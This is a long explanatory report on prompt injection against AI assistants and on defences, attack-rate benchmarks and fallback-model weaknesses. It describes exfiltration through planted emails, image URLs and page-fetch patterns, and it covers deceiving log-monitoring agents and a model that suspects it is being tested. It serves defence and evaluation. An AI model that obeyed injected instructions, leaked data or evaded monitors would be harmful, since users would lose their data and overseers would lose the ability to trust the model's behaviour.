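OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) drew on research into thousands of AI security incidents for this edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger more than the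 number of recorded incidents.

### Why an access check lets a deceived agent through

Most companies already control who can open which files, and OWASP advises them to run an agent's tools under the identity of the user it is serving. If the assistant instead connected to the contract store through an administrator's account, an injection in any employee's mail could reach everybody's files. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot follows this approach and runs every prompt with the rights of the person who entered it.

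Those rights are still enough for the attack on the purchasing manager to succeed. The planted email makes the assistant request a contract. The contract store confirms that the request comes from the manager's account and that she may read the contract, so it opens the contract. The store cannot distinguish the manager's own request from one that a stranger prompted, because both arrive under her account. EchoLeak succeeded in a system with access checks of this kind.

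To stop the request, the permission has to depend on the task as well as the user. If U is the set of records the user may read and T is the set the task needs, the agent should be able to read only the records in both:

agent's access = U ∩ T

Suppose the manager can open 60,000 old emails and 4,000 contracts, and 40 new messages arrived overnight. An assistant with her full access rights exposes all 64,040 items to a successful injection, while one that can open only what it needs for the morning summary exposes 40. Like ROPE's rules, T has to be fixed before the model reads any outside text, or an attacker could enlarge it.

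Credentials need similar limits. An assistant usually proves its right to use another service with an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary password. OWASP recommends tokens that cover only the necessary actions, and a company can also make them expire within minutes. If an injection makes the assistant send its token to an attacker, the attacker has only a few minutes to use it. But early expiry doesn't stop the assistant from misusing the token, since opening a contract and fetching a web page takes seconds.

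Expiry matters most when tokens leak in bulk, because an expired token is useless to a thief. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* describes a misconfigured database that reportedly exposed about 1.5 million authentication tokens, along with some 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The AEPD adds that an agent given credentials for one purpose should not be able to reuse them for another, and that organisations should search its memory for leftover credentials and delete them.

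### Redaction, separate sessions and memory

When an agent needs only part of a document, a program can redact the rest before the model reads it, for instance by replacing each bank account number with a placeholder such as ACCOUNT-1. The model writes its answer using the placeholder, and the program puts the real number back for the user. An injection that makes the model send out the account number would send only the placeholder. The real number can still leak if the program restores it before the user's browser loads any images in the answer. A placeholder in an image's address would then become the real number, and the browser would send it to the server named in that address.

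Redaction doesn't work when the model has to reason about the hidden value, as when the manager asks which of two suppliers is cheaper. It also depends on finding everything that needs hiding. The AEPD suggests using small language models to sort and clean data as it passes between the steps of a job. These models would handle free text better than fixed patterns can, but they would also read the stranger's text, so an injection could instruct them to leave a secret unmasked. Hidden metadata needs removing as well, since a contract file may carry its edit history, including prices from earlier drafts.

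Another measure is to keep public and private material in separate sessions. The manager could use one session to read supplier websites, with no access to company data, and another to work on contracts, with no way to contact the outside world. An injection in either session could not leak company data. To compare a contract price with a price on a website, the manager would have to copy the public price into the private session. Some hostile text might be copied with it, but that session would still have no way to send data out. Copying contract data into the public session would undo the separation.

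Shared memory can also bring sensitive data back within the model's reach, for example if the assistant loads saved contract prices into the browsing session. The AEPD therefore recommends dividing memory by job and, where necessary, by case and user, either physically or through access rules. It also recommends strict retention periods, regular cleaning and the option to switch off persistent memory for risky steps, partly so that injected instructions don't survive into later sessions. Telling the model to disregard stored data would not have the same effect, because the data would still be there for an injection to exploit.

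General-purpose personal assistants encourage users to share more data, because they become more useful as they learn about the user's habits, messages and accounts. The ICO warns that such products could accumulate extensive information about users and the people they deal with, and undermine protections such as encryption by combining data from many secure services. It attributes this risk more to business models and product design than to the technology. A company that buys a narrower assistant, or erases its memory after each job, loses some convenience because staff have to repeat their preferences.

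### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot fault of early 2026

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on an email or document. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a given label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule, using a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule protected the email's text but did not hide that the email existed.

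An injected instruction can't bypass a label rule that removes sensitive text before it reaches the model. But according to Microsoft's documentation, its rule covers emails only if they were sent since 1 January 2025, and files only if they are in SharePoint Online or OneDrive for Business. It excludes calendar invitations. Microsoft's software also can't scan a file that a user uploads directly into a prompt. An administrator who writes a rule for confidential material could easily and wrongly assume that it protects a contract attached to a 2024 email.

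In early 2026 the rule also failed on material it was supposed to cover. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails in its answers. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably included whole threads, including emails other people had written.

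Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained no unauthorised access had occurred. That can be true, because users could already read their own sent mail and the access check had nothing to refuse. But administrators had set the rule to keep those messages away from the model, and that protection failed. This failure of governance involved no attacker, but if an email like EchoLeak's had arrived in those weeks, the confidential messages in Sent Items could have been within its reach.

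Office 365 for IT Pros considered labelled mail in Sent Items an easy case to test before release. It still recommends the label rule, along with a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Customers can also run their own tests. The AEPD advises organisations to keep a fixed set of test cases with known correct results and repeat them when a system changes. Adding a labelled test email in every folder to that set would take little work and would have revealed this fault on the first run.

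### Why filters on outgoing data miss so much

Data loss prevention software blocks or reports sensitive data leaving an organisation. Microsoft has a version in preview that stops Copilot from searching the web when a user's prompt contains a recognisable type of sensitive information, such as a credit card or passport number. Copilot can still answer from the company's own files. This helps prevent careless leaks by employees, but it checks only the text the user types. A prompt such as "Summarise my new mail" contains nothing sensitive, so the filter would not react to a leak that began with a hostile email.

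A filter on the assistant's outgoing requests is better placed, but it needs a pattern to recognise. Card numbers have a standard format and a check digit, while a negotiated discount or a plan to drop a supplier has neither. A deceived model can also disguise data before sending it by paraphrasing a contract clause, writing figures as words, encoding the text in other characters, or splitting it across several requests. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary of the new list by the security company Citadelo, recommends judging the risk of disclosure by what a recipient could learn, whatever the text looks like, but a pattern filter checks only the text's form.

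Requests can even reveal a secret without containing any of it. Suppose the assistant may fetch any of 1,000 product pages on an approved website, and the attacker can see which pages it fetches. There are a million possible prices from £0.00 to £9,999.99, and a million ways to fetch two pages in order (1,000 × 1,000), so the assistant could reveal any of those prices by fetching two pages. Every address would be on the allow-list, and a filter that checked each request separately could not find the price.

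The AEPD describes a related problem it calls model leakage, in which a series of harmless-looking questions and partial answers together reveal something confidential. It recommends checking for suspicious connections between queries and monitoring patterns over long periods. This monitoring might catch the two-page trick if the assistant repeated it for hundreds of prices, but probably not if the attacker wanted only one price.

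### Why an inventory must record who can write to each source

Before a company can restrict an agent's access, it has to know what data it holds. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records each source's origin, format, owner and lineage (where the data came from and how they changed). An inventory made for privacy tends to focus on who can read each source. For prompt injection, it also has to record who can write to each source, because anyone who can do so can try to instruct an agent that reads it. Emailing an assistant is one way of talking to it, and Krebs on Security (2026) lists the operator's full control over who and what can talk to the assistant among the core tenets of securing agents.

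| Source | Who can read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's mailbox | The manager | Anyone who knows the address |
| Contract files | The manager and the legal department | The legal department, and suppliers whose drafts it stores |
| Calendar | The manager's team | Anyone who can send an invitation |
| Assistant's saved notes | The manager | The assistant, influenced by anyone whose text it has read |
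| Supplier websites | Everyone | The suppliers, and customers who post reviews |
| Approved price list | The purchasing department | Two named employees |

*An illustrative inventory for the mailbox assistant.*

The contract store contains text from outsiders, although it would seem to be one of the company's safest sources if judged only by who can read it. Few people can read the mailbox but anyone can write to it, so it is both worth stealing from and easy to attack. The approved price list is the only source of private data that outsiders cannot write to directly.

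Even that entry can be misleading without a record of where the text came from. If one of the two employees pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the price list, the employee is recorded as the writer even though the supplier wrote the text. Permissions also change. If the legal department invites a supplier to edit a draft in a shared folder, an inventory from the previous month will not list that supplier as a writer.

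### Logs that become a second store of secrets

Data minimisation conflicts with advice on detecting attacks. The detailed logs that David C recommends could include the model's full input, output and tool calls. For the mailbox assistant, such a log would contain every email it had summarised and every contract it had opened. Even a company that carefully restricts the live assistant could build up a large collection of company secrets in the log.

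According to the AEPD, logs deter abuse and let an organisation trace what an agent did, but they can also be used to monitor employees, and a breach exposes their contents. The risk grows when several tasks share one model, because its log then collects personal data from all of them, sometimes on an outside provider's servers.

The AEPD proposes that shared components record only the origin and type of each request. The organisation would log the contents separately for each job, with pseudonyms instead of users' names and a deletion date. This avoids storing all the data together, but the contents are still kept. A company could instead record only the destination and size of each outgoing request. It would then see that the assistant had contacted an unknown server, but not which prices had left or whom it needed to notify. Keeping the full text for a short period, with access limited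 to a few investigators, seems a reasonable compromise, although the company might discover an attack only after deleting the text.

Logs also preserve the attacker's text. The ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate system or agent to monitor an agent's logs and intervene. If that monitor is a language model, an injected instruction in the log can deceive it, as happened to the log-reading agents in the case Clubic reported. The monitor therefore needs narrow access too.

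### The mailbox that mixes strangers' text with private records

A mailbox is a harder case, because the assistant needs both the strangers' text and the private records to serve its purpose. The two are often in the same message. For example, a supplier asks a question, the manager replies with a confidential price, and the supplier's next email quotes the whole exchange. A label or access rule that applies to a whole message must either admit both the price and the supplier's text or exclude both.

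The AEPD recommends processing such unstructured material first, by labelling it automatically, extracting the details the agent needs and removing unnecessary personal data. The agent then receives less data, but the extracted details may still include text an attacker wrote, since even a subject line can contain an instruction.

The company could also have a model read each outside email in isolation, as in the map-reduce pattern. An injected instruction could then reach only the message it arrived in, whose contents its author already knows. But the assistant could connect messages only through restricted answers, such as a category and a date, so it might not notice that three suppliers had raised their prices in the same week. Some of the people the ICO consulted warned that too little access would significantly limit what agents can do, as it would with this mailbox.

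### What would have reduced the loss of the contract prices

The planted email took one supplier's prices, but its author could just as easily have asked for every contract.

The assistant didn't need the contract files to summarise new mail, and removing its access to them during the morning summary would have protected the prices they contained. Removing web fetching would also have stopped this attack, but not a leak through an image or a link. Limiting the assistant to new mail would not have protected the contracts, but it would have kept years of old correspondence out of the attacker's reach.

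A "Confidential" label on the contract would have protected the prices in it if the label rule covered the file and worked properly, but it would not have protected the same prices in an unlabelled email. Redaction would have left the attacker with placeholders if the program had recognised the prices. An outgoing filter would probably have missed the prices, because a price in a web address looks like any other number. Short-lived credentials and limits on memory would not have prevented the theft, because the assistant used valid access and the theft was over within one session.

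Access limits help less when the task itself requires sensitive data. If a manager asks the assistant to compare a supplier's emailed quote with the current contract, the assistant has to read both the untrusted email and the contract. Giving it access to only that contract protects the others. For that contract, the company still depends on the model's resistance to prompt injection and on controls over what the assistant can send out.

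## Whether a low measured attack rate is good enough

How far a company can rely on a model's resistance depends on how many attacks the model will face, as well as how often each one works. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that resists 99.9% of attempts, p is 0.1%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 attempts and to more than 99% with 5,000.

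The purchasing manager would notice a thousand emails from the same stranger, but an attacker could instead send one identical email to each of a thousand managers, without having to choose a victim. Anthropic describes this danger in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model.

### Why real attempts are correlated

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, but measured results don't match its predictions. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, with strong injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have succeeded in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

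The most likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. An attacker soon breaks the easy ones, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. Suppose one company in ten has set up its assistant so that 1% of attempts succeed, while no attempts succeed at the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on a company picked at random has a 10% chance of success, compared with 63% if every company's assistant had the same 0.1% rate.

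This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average is still one successful attempt per thousand, with the successes concentrated on fewer victims. A company that knows only the average can't tell whether it is one of the nine safe companies or the one that an attacker will break into repeatedly.

Attack successes can also be correlated across companies when attackers send bulk email. If a thousand companies use the same assistant with the same settings, a message that works on one will probably work on many. An average success rate of 0.1% could then mean that a rare message succeeds at almost every company while nearly all others fail everywhere. This possibility matters most to the company selling the assistant, which would have to deal with all the leaks at once.

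The formula keeps p fixed, but attackers can also raise it from one attempt to the next by studying each failure and rewriting the injection. Guo and colleagues' new attacker did this against their improved GPT-5-Mini.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

Willison's view that 99% is a failing grade assumes an attacker can keep searching for the remaining 1%. Anthropic argues that real attackers are in a weaker position than those in its toughest tests, because they usually don't know how the target is set up and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

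Anthropic's argument is strongest for a system that a company has built for itself. An outsider can't see the mailbox assistant's tools, its standing instructions or the wording of the manager's request, and learns very little when an injection fails. The argument is much weaker for a product that anyone can subscribe to. An attacker can open an account, test injections there until one works, and then send that one to a victim once. Aim Labs needed several attempts to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a criminal could have made those attempts in their own account.

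Attackers may not need many attempts on the target itself. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that builds a library of strategies while attacking one set of models, then uses the library against a model it has not attacked before. It makes about ten queries per test case. On 21 held-out cases in coding, tool use and computer use, it succeeded in 62% against GPT-5.1 and 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

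Both targets date from 2025, and newer models would probably resist more of these attacks. The small number of queries matters more here, because ten emails spread over ten weeks would not stand out in a busy mailbox. But the attacker in this test saw the agent's final answer after each query and learned whether the attack had worked, while a stranger sending email would know only whether any data had arrived.

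Detection is also less certain than Anthropic implies. David C recommends looking for runs of failed tool calls, but a model that ignores an injection makes no unusual tool calls. A prompt injection probe might flag the email if it recognises the text.

### A public competition and the benchmark built from it

Public competitions give attackers time and a reason to keep trying. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Gray Swan worked on the study with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with more than 8,000 successes across 41 realistic scenarios. That total is a poor measure of how hard the models were to fool, because it depends partly on how many people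 took part and how long they kept trying. But the results do show that none of the 13 models was immune, including those that already had defences.

Gray Swan runs such competitions regularly and has built a benchmark from them with the two government institutes and several developers. For the edition in Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan removed duplicate submissions and kept 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools, or operates a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying files, or making a payment the user didn't intend.

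Within 15 attempts, 1.0% of attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the rate was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%. Almost all the successes against Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. In tool use, the category closest to the mailbox assistant's work, the rate was 0.0%.

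The comparison is imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against injection, but tested the other models as offered to the public, with any safeguards their developers include. Anthropic left out models that were targets in recent competitions, which tend to do worse because contestants had tailored attacks to them. Anthropic also chose which results to publish. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap between 1.0% and 24% or more. The benchmark is useful evidence that a company's choice of model matters a great deal.

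It is less useful for estimating how often a given model will fail. In July, Anthropic reported that 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The model's figure in September was 4.8%.

| Model | July, within 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, within 10 attempts | September, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
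| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

*Chance that an attacker succeeds in Gray Swan's benchmark. September figures from Anthropic; July figures as reported by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.*

The benchmark had changed between the two dates. Dropping the older models made room for nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, over a third of the September total. Fable 5's figure also more than doubled, which suggests that the new material was harder and that neither model had become weaker. Gray Swan had begun to include answers from fallback models, which take over when a safety filter blocks the first model. These did slightly better than Fable 5 itself, so they can't explain the rise in its figure.

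On the same test, Fable 5.1's attack rate was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure would make the reduction look like only half, because the test changed between the two. The July figures for other developers' models can't be compared directly with the September figures either. Schneier quotes a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times that of Opus 5, but both figures come from the earlier version of the test.

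### What a stronger attacker did to the same models

A benchmark of fixed attacks measures resistance to what people have already tried. Anthropic also uses attackers that adapt, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) to explain why. *The Attacker Moves Second* designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rate was near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, which a real attacker can study first.

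Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, comes closer to that situation. It combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from human experts. For coding agents, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models. It then gives Shade 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models, which Shade has not necessarily trained against.

Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

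| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

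*Share of attempts that succeeded in coding environments and, in brackets, scenarios with at least one success. All models reasoned before acting. Figures from Anthropic.*

A measured attack rate depends heavily on the attacker. The share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% in one test to 90.93% in another with a different attacker. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which fairly described the results Anthropic had at the time.

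Against Fable 5.1, probes cut the success rate of individual attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, which would matter a great deal if an attacker got only one try. But they blocked every attempt in only two more of the 40 scenarios. With 200 attempts at each scenario, an attacker who succeeds even one time in eight will nearly always get through at least once.

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, because few criminals will have practised on the exact scenarios they attack. That is reasonable, and 56.87% is not the chance that the next hostile email will work. However, anyone can buy a coding agent, and some of its tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, are easy to guess. An attacker could therefore write and practise on scenarios quite similar to a victim's.

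Attacks succeeded much less often when models operated a computer through the screen. A version of Shade that had also practised on the test cases succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts, each in a different scenario out of 14. Earlier in the year, the pattern was the reverse. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in coding, but that in screen-based work 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. A company that concluded from this that coding was safe would have been wrong about later models, because attacks on them succeeded in coding once Gray Swan had built a better attacker.

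### The weakness in the fallback model

Every successful attack by the stronger Shade in the Fable 5.1 test was against an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself and obeyed none of the injections. If Opus 4.8 also received 64% of the attack attempts, nearly nine in ten of those must have succeeded.

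Fable 5.1's own perfect score comes from a selected sample, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The test therefore doesn't establish how the model would have handled those requests. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did follow some of the injections.

The attacker's text seems to influence which model answers. Opus 4.8 produced 95% of valid responses with the earlier version of Shade, but received about 64% of requests with the stronger one. Both versions worked on the same 40 scenarios, so the user's task alone can't explain the difference. An injected instruction that looks like a hacking request could therefore trigger a filter meant to prevent misuse, and the filter would then pass the instruction to a model that is easier to fool.

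Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks did not reveal this weakness, which became visible only when the attacker was good enough to exploit it. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs in that benchmark also fell back to Opus 4.8. Across all scenarios, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that the fallback model handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Those rates are practically the same, and Anthropic rightly concluded that fallbacks did no harm on that benchmark.

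Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing across Anthropic's products, the classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than they had with Fable 5.1, so fewer ordinary requests should reach the weaker model. But that figure comes from normal use, and an attacker might still trigger a fallback on purpose.

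The lesson also applies to any product that switches between models. Many applications send easy requests to a cheaper model, or use another when their usual one is busy. If a company measures the attack rate only for its main model, a hostile email could still go to a model it hasn't tested.

### What a result of zero means

Anthropic's best results come from its browser test, in which professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 110 simulated environments and each attack was tried ten times. Without special safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, across ten of the environments. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded. Opus 5 had the same result in July on 129 scenarios, and The Decoder asked in its headline whether that might have solved prompt injection for browsers.

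The fallback weakness also appeared here. Of the 29 attempts that succeeded without safeguards, 21 came after a fallback, and Opus 4.8 accounted for 20 of those. Among the models tested in September, only Fable 5 failed with auto mode on, in a single attack after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged all the scenarios to be low severity.

A result of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero, even if the test is perfectly realistic. If 2.7% of all environments of this kind were vulnerable, a test of 110 chosen at random would still find no vulnerable environment about one time in twenty. Zero out of 110 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. Running each attack ten times adds little information, because the attempts resemble one another.

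The design of the test matters more than its size. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on newer models without anyone revising them to get past auto mode. The zero means that auto mode stopped a good collection of attacks written for an older target. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied auto mode, the kind of attacker that Nasr and colleagues used.

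Trajectory Labs' result of zero successes in 720 attempts has the same weakness, because its testers also developed their attacks against an older Claude. By the same calculation, zero successes across its 72 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Willison's objection to auto mode would apply even if the test had been much larger. If a malicious step looks the same as a normal one, as in his example of a helper program that secretly steals data, the classifier can't tell them apart. A high score on suspicious-looking attacks is no evidence that it would catch such a step. Rehberger's successful attacks on auto mode support Willison's caution.

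### Whether newer models are safer

If models keep improving, a company might reasonably accept today's attack rate and wait for a lower one. The trend on Gray Swan's benchmark is encouraging. On the July version, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the September version, Fable 5.1 did better than both Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Nguyen and colleagues found a less regular pattern across developers. In their benchmark, INFUSE, agents type commands to carry out 40 jobs, such as repairing code or deploying software. The agents come across injected instructions in places such as file names, settings files and terminal output. The researchers tested 19 models without defences in 26,220 attacked runs. A second language model judged each run and counted the attack as successful only if the injection had affected what the agent did or decided. On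 average across the models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs.

The attack rate for OpenAI's models fell from 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller version of GPT-5, had a lower rate than any of them, 8.4%. A preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate in the study, 41.9%, compared with 17.6% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the smallest and newest was the most resistant.

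GPT-5 seems to have been vulnerable because it often treated an injected instruction as a step it had to complete before the user's task, and then did both. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many users would have seen only the completed work.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why one of their lowest attack rates is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack rate of only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and an agent that stops early has fewer chances to follow injected instructions. Automatic checks for traces of an attack, such as stolen files or changed passwords, found successful attacks in 11.4% of the same model's runs.

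The software around a model also affects how often attacks on it succeed. The researchers took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple setup and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the same models. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once might also have failed on a second try in the original setup. Even so, a model's attack rate in one product poorly predicts its rate in another.

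A single setting can change the measured attack rate. Against the computer-use version of Shade, Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of attempts when it reasoned before acting and 3.57% when it didn't. Gray Swan discovered that earlier system cards had labelled some results as coming from models that didn't reason first, when in fact they had. A change in a default setting caused the mistake.

The newest models in INFUSE are several generations old, so it can't settle the question for today's models. Anthropic's own results are mixed. Sonnet 5 is older than Fable 5.1 but resisted both versions of Shade better when neither model had probes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A new model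 can be better at most things but worse at resisting injections, so a company should check the prompt-injection figures before each upgrade.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which showed 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. About one in 10,000 direct attempts and one in 35 indirect attempts therefore succeeded. The mailbox assistant would face indirect injection. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored above 97% on the company's own tests of indirect injection, but in July 20% of attackers broke it within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests differ, but a model that scores in the high nineties on single attempts can easily do poorly against an attacker who tries repeatedly.

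PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against prompt injection, describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. If PromptArmor is right, every other known benchmark that tested Carbon would have given it a perfect score even though it was vulnerable.

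Testing may become less reliable as models improve. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may be warier of a strange email than it would be in a real mailbox, and the measured attack rate would then be too low.

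### Attacks that the rate doesn't count

Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets a model to follow an injected instruction. An attacker can also succeed without giving any instruction. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes an attack that researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft call agent data injection. The attacker falsifies a detail that the agent relies on, such as the name of an email's sender or the label of a button on a web page. The agent then does what its user asked, but relies on false information.

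This works because agents separate trusted details from outside text with punctuation and tags. A language model infers what those marks mean instead of reading them by strict rules, as an ordinary program does, so it can mistake an outsider's imitation for the real thing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on several products, including Claude in Chrome, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one case, a planted product review caused a browser agent to place an order when it was trying to open a longer version of a review.

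Suppose the manager asks the mailbox assistant to send the price schedule to whoever signed the supplier's latest email. If a stranger could make one message look like two, the second apparently from the supplier, the assistant might send the stranger the prices without being told to do so by the message. Even a model that had learned to refuse every injected instruction would still send them. The Shade and Gray Swan results don't measure how often this would happen.

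### When a company can accept the rate

An acceptable rate depends on who is likely to attack and what they could take. Suppose the manager's mailbox receives 50 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% a year. In a company with 1,000 such mailboxes, the same rate would produce about 50 leaks a year on average. Some companies might accept that if each leak exposed one morning's mail, but few would if each could expose every contract.

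The 0.1% in this example is Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, so it is a plausible guide to how often bulk attackers who reuse known methods would succeed. Most injections researchers have found on the public web are cruder than those in the benchmark. Against these attackers, it is worth paying for a model that 1% of them can break within 15 attempts over one that 50% can.

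A competitor who wants one particular company's prices, and has time to practise on a copy of its assistant, is closer to Shade. The company can't rely on the 0.1% figure for that attacker. The results for the stronger Shade aren't a reliable substitute either, because they depend on scenarios that differ from the company's own. Planning for a successful attack is safer than estimating its probability. The company can then reduce the loss by removing the assistant's access to the contract files when a task doesn't need them, or by enforcing rules about where their contents may go.

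Limits written in ordinary code can fail too, but engineers can often trace a failure to a specific cause. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, traced a leak in CaMeL to the handover between agents and redesigned it. A developer whose trained model fails one time in a thousand can add the successful attack to the next round of training, but can't trace the failure to a line of code or be sure that a reworded version of the attack won't work.

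## Whether fixed limits and human approval hold up in use

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, lets many people turn on limits enforced by ordinary code. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving the system, the last stage of a leak. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. If the purchasing manager's assistant worked this way, the planted email could still get it to request a page on the attacker's server, but the request would never arrive, so nothing would appear in the attacker's log. OpenAI calls the restrictions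 deterministic and completely turns off any feature for which it can't give a strong guarantee of this kind.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it access to the network |
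| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but users can upload their own |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps, managed workplaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex, the coding agent | No change to its network access |

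*Summarised from OpenAI's help page.*

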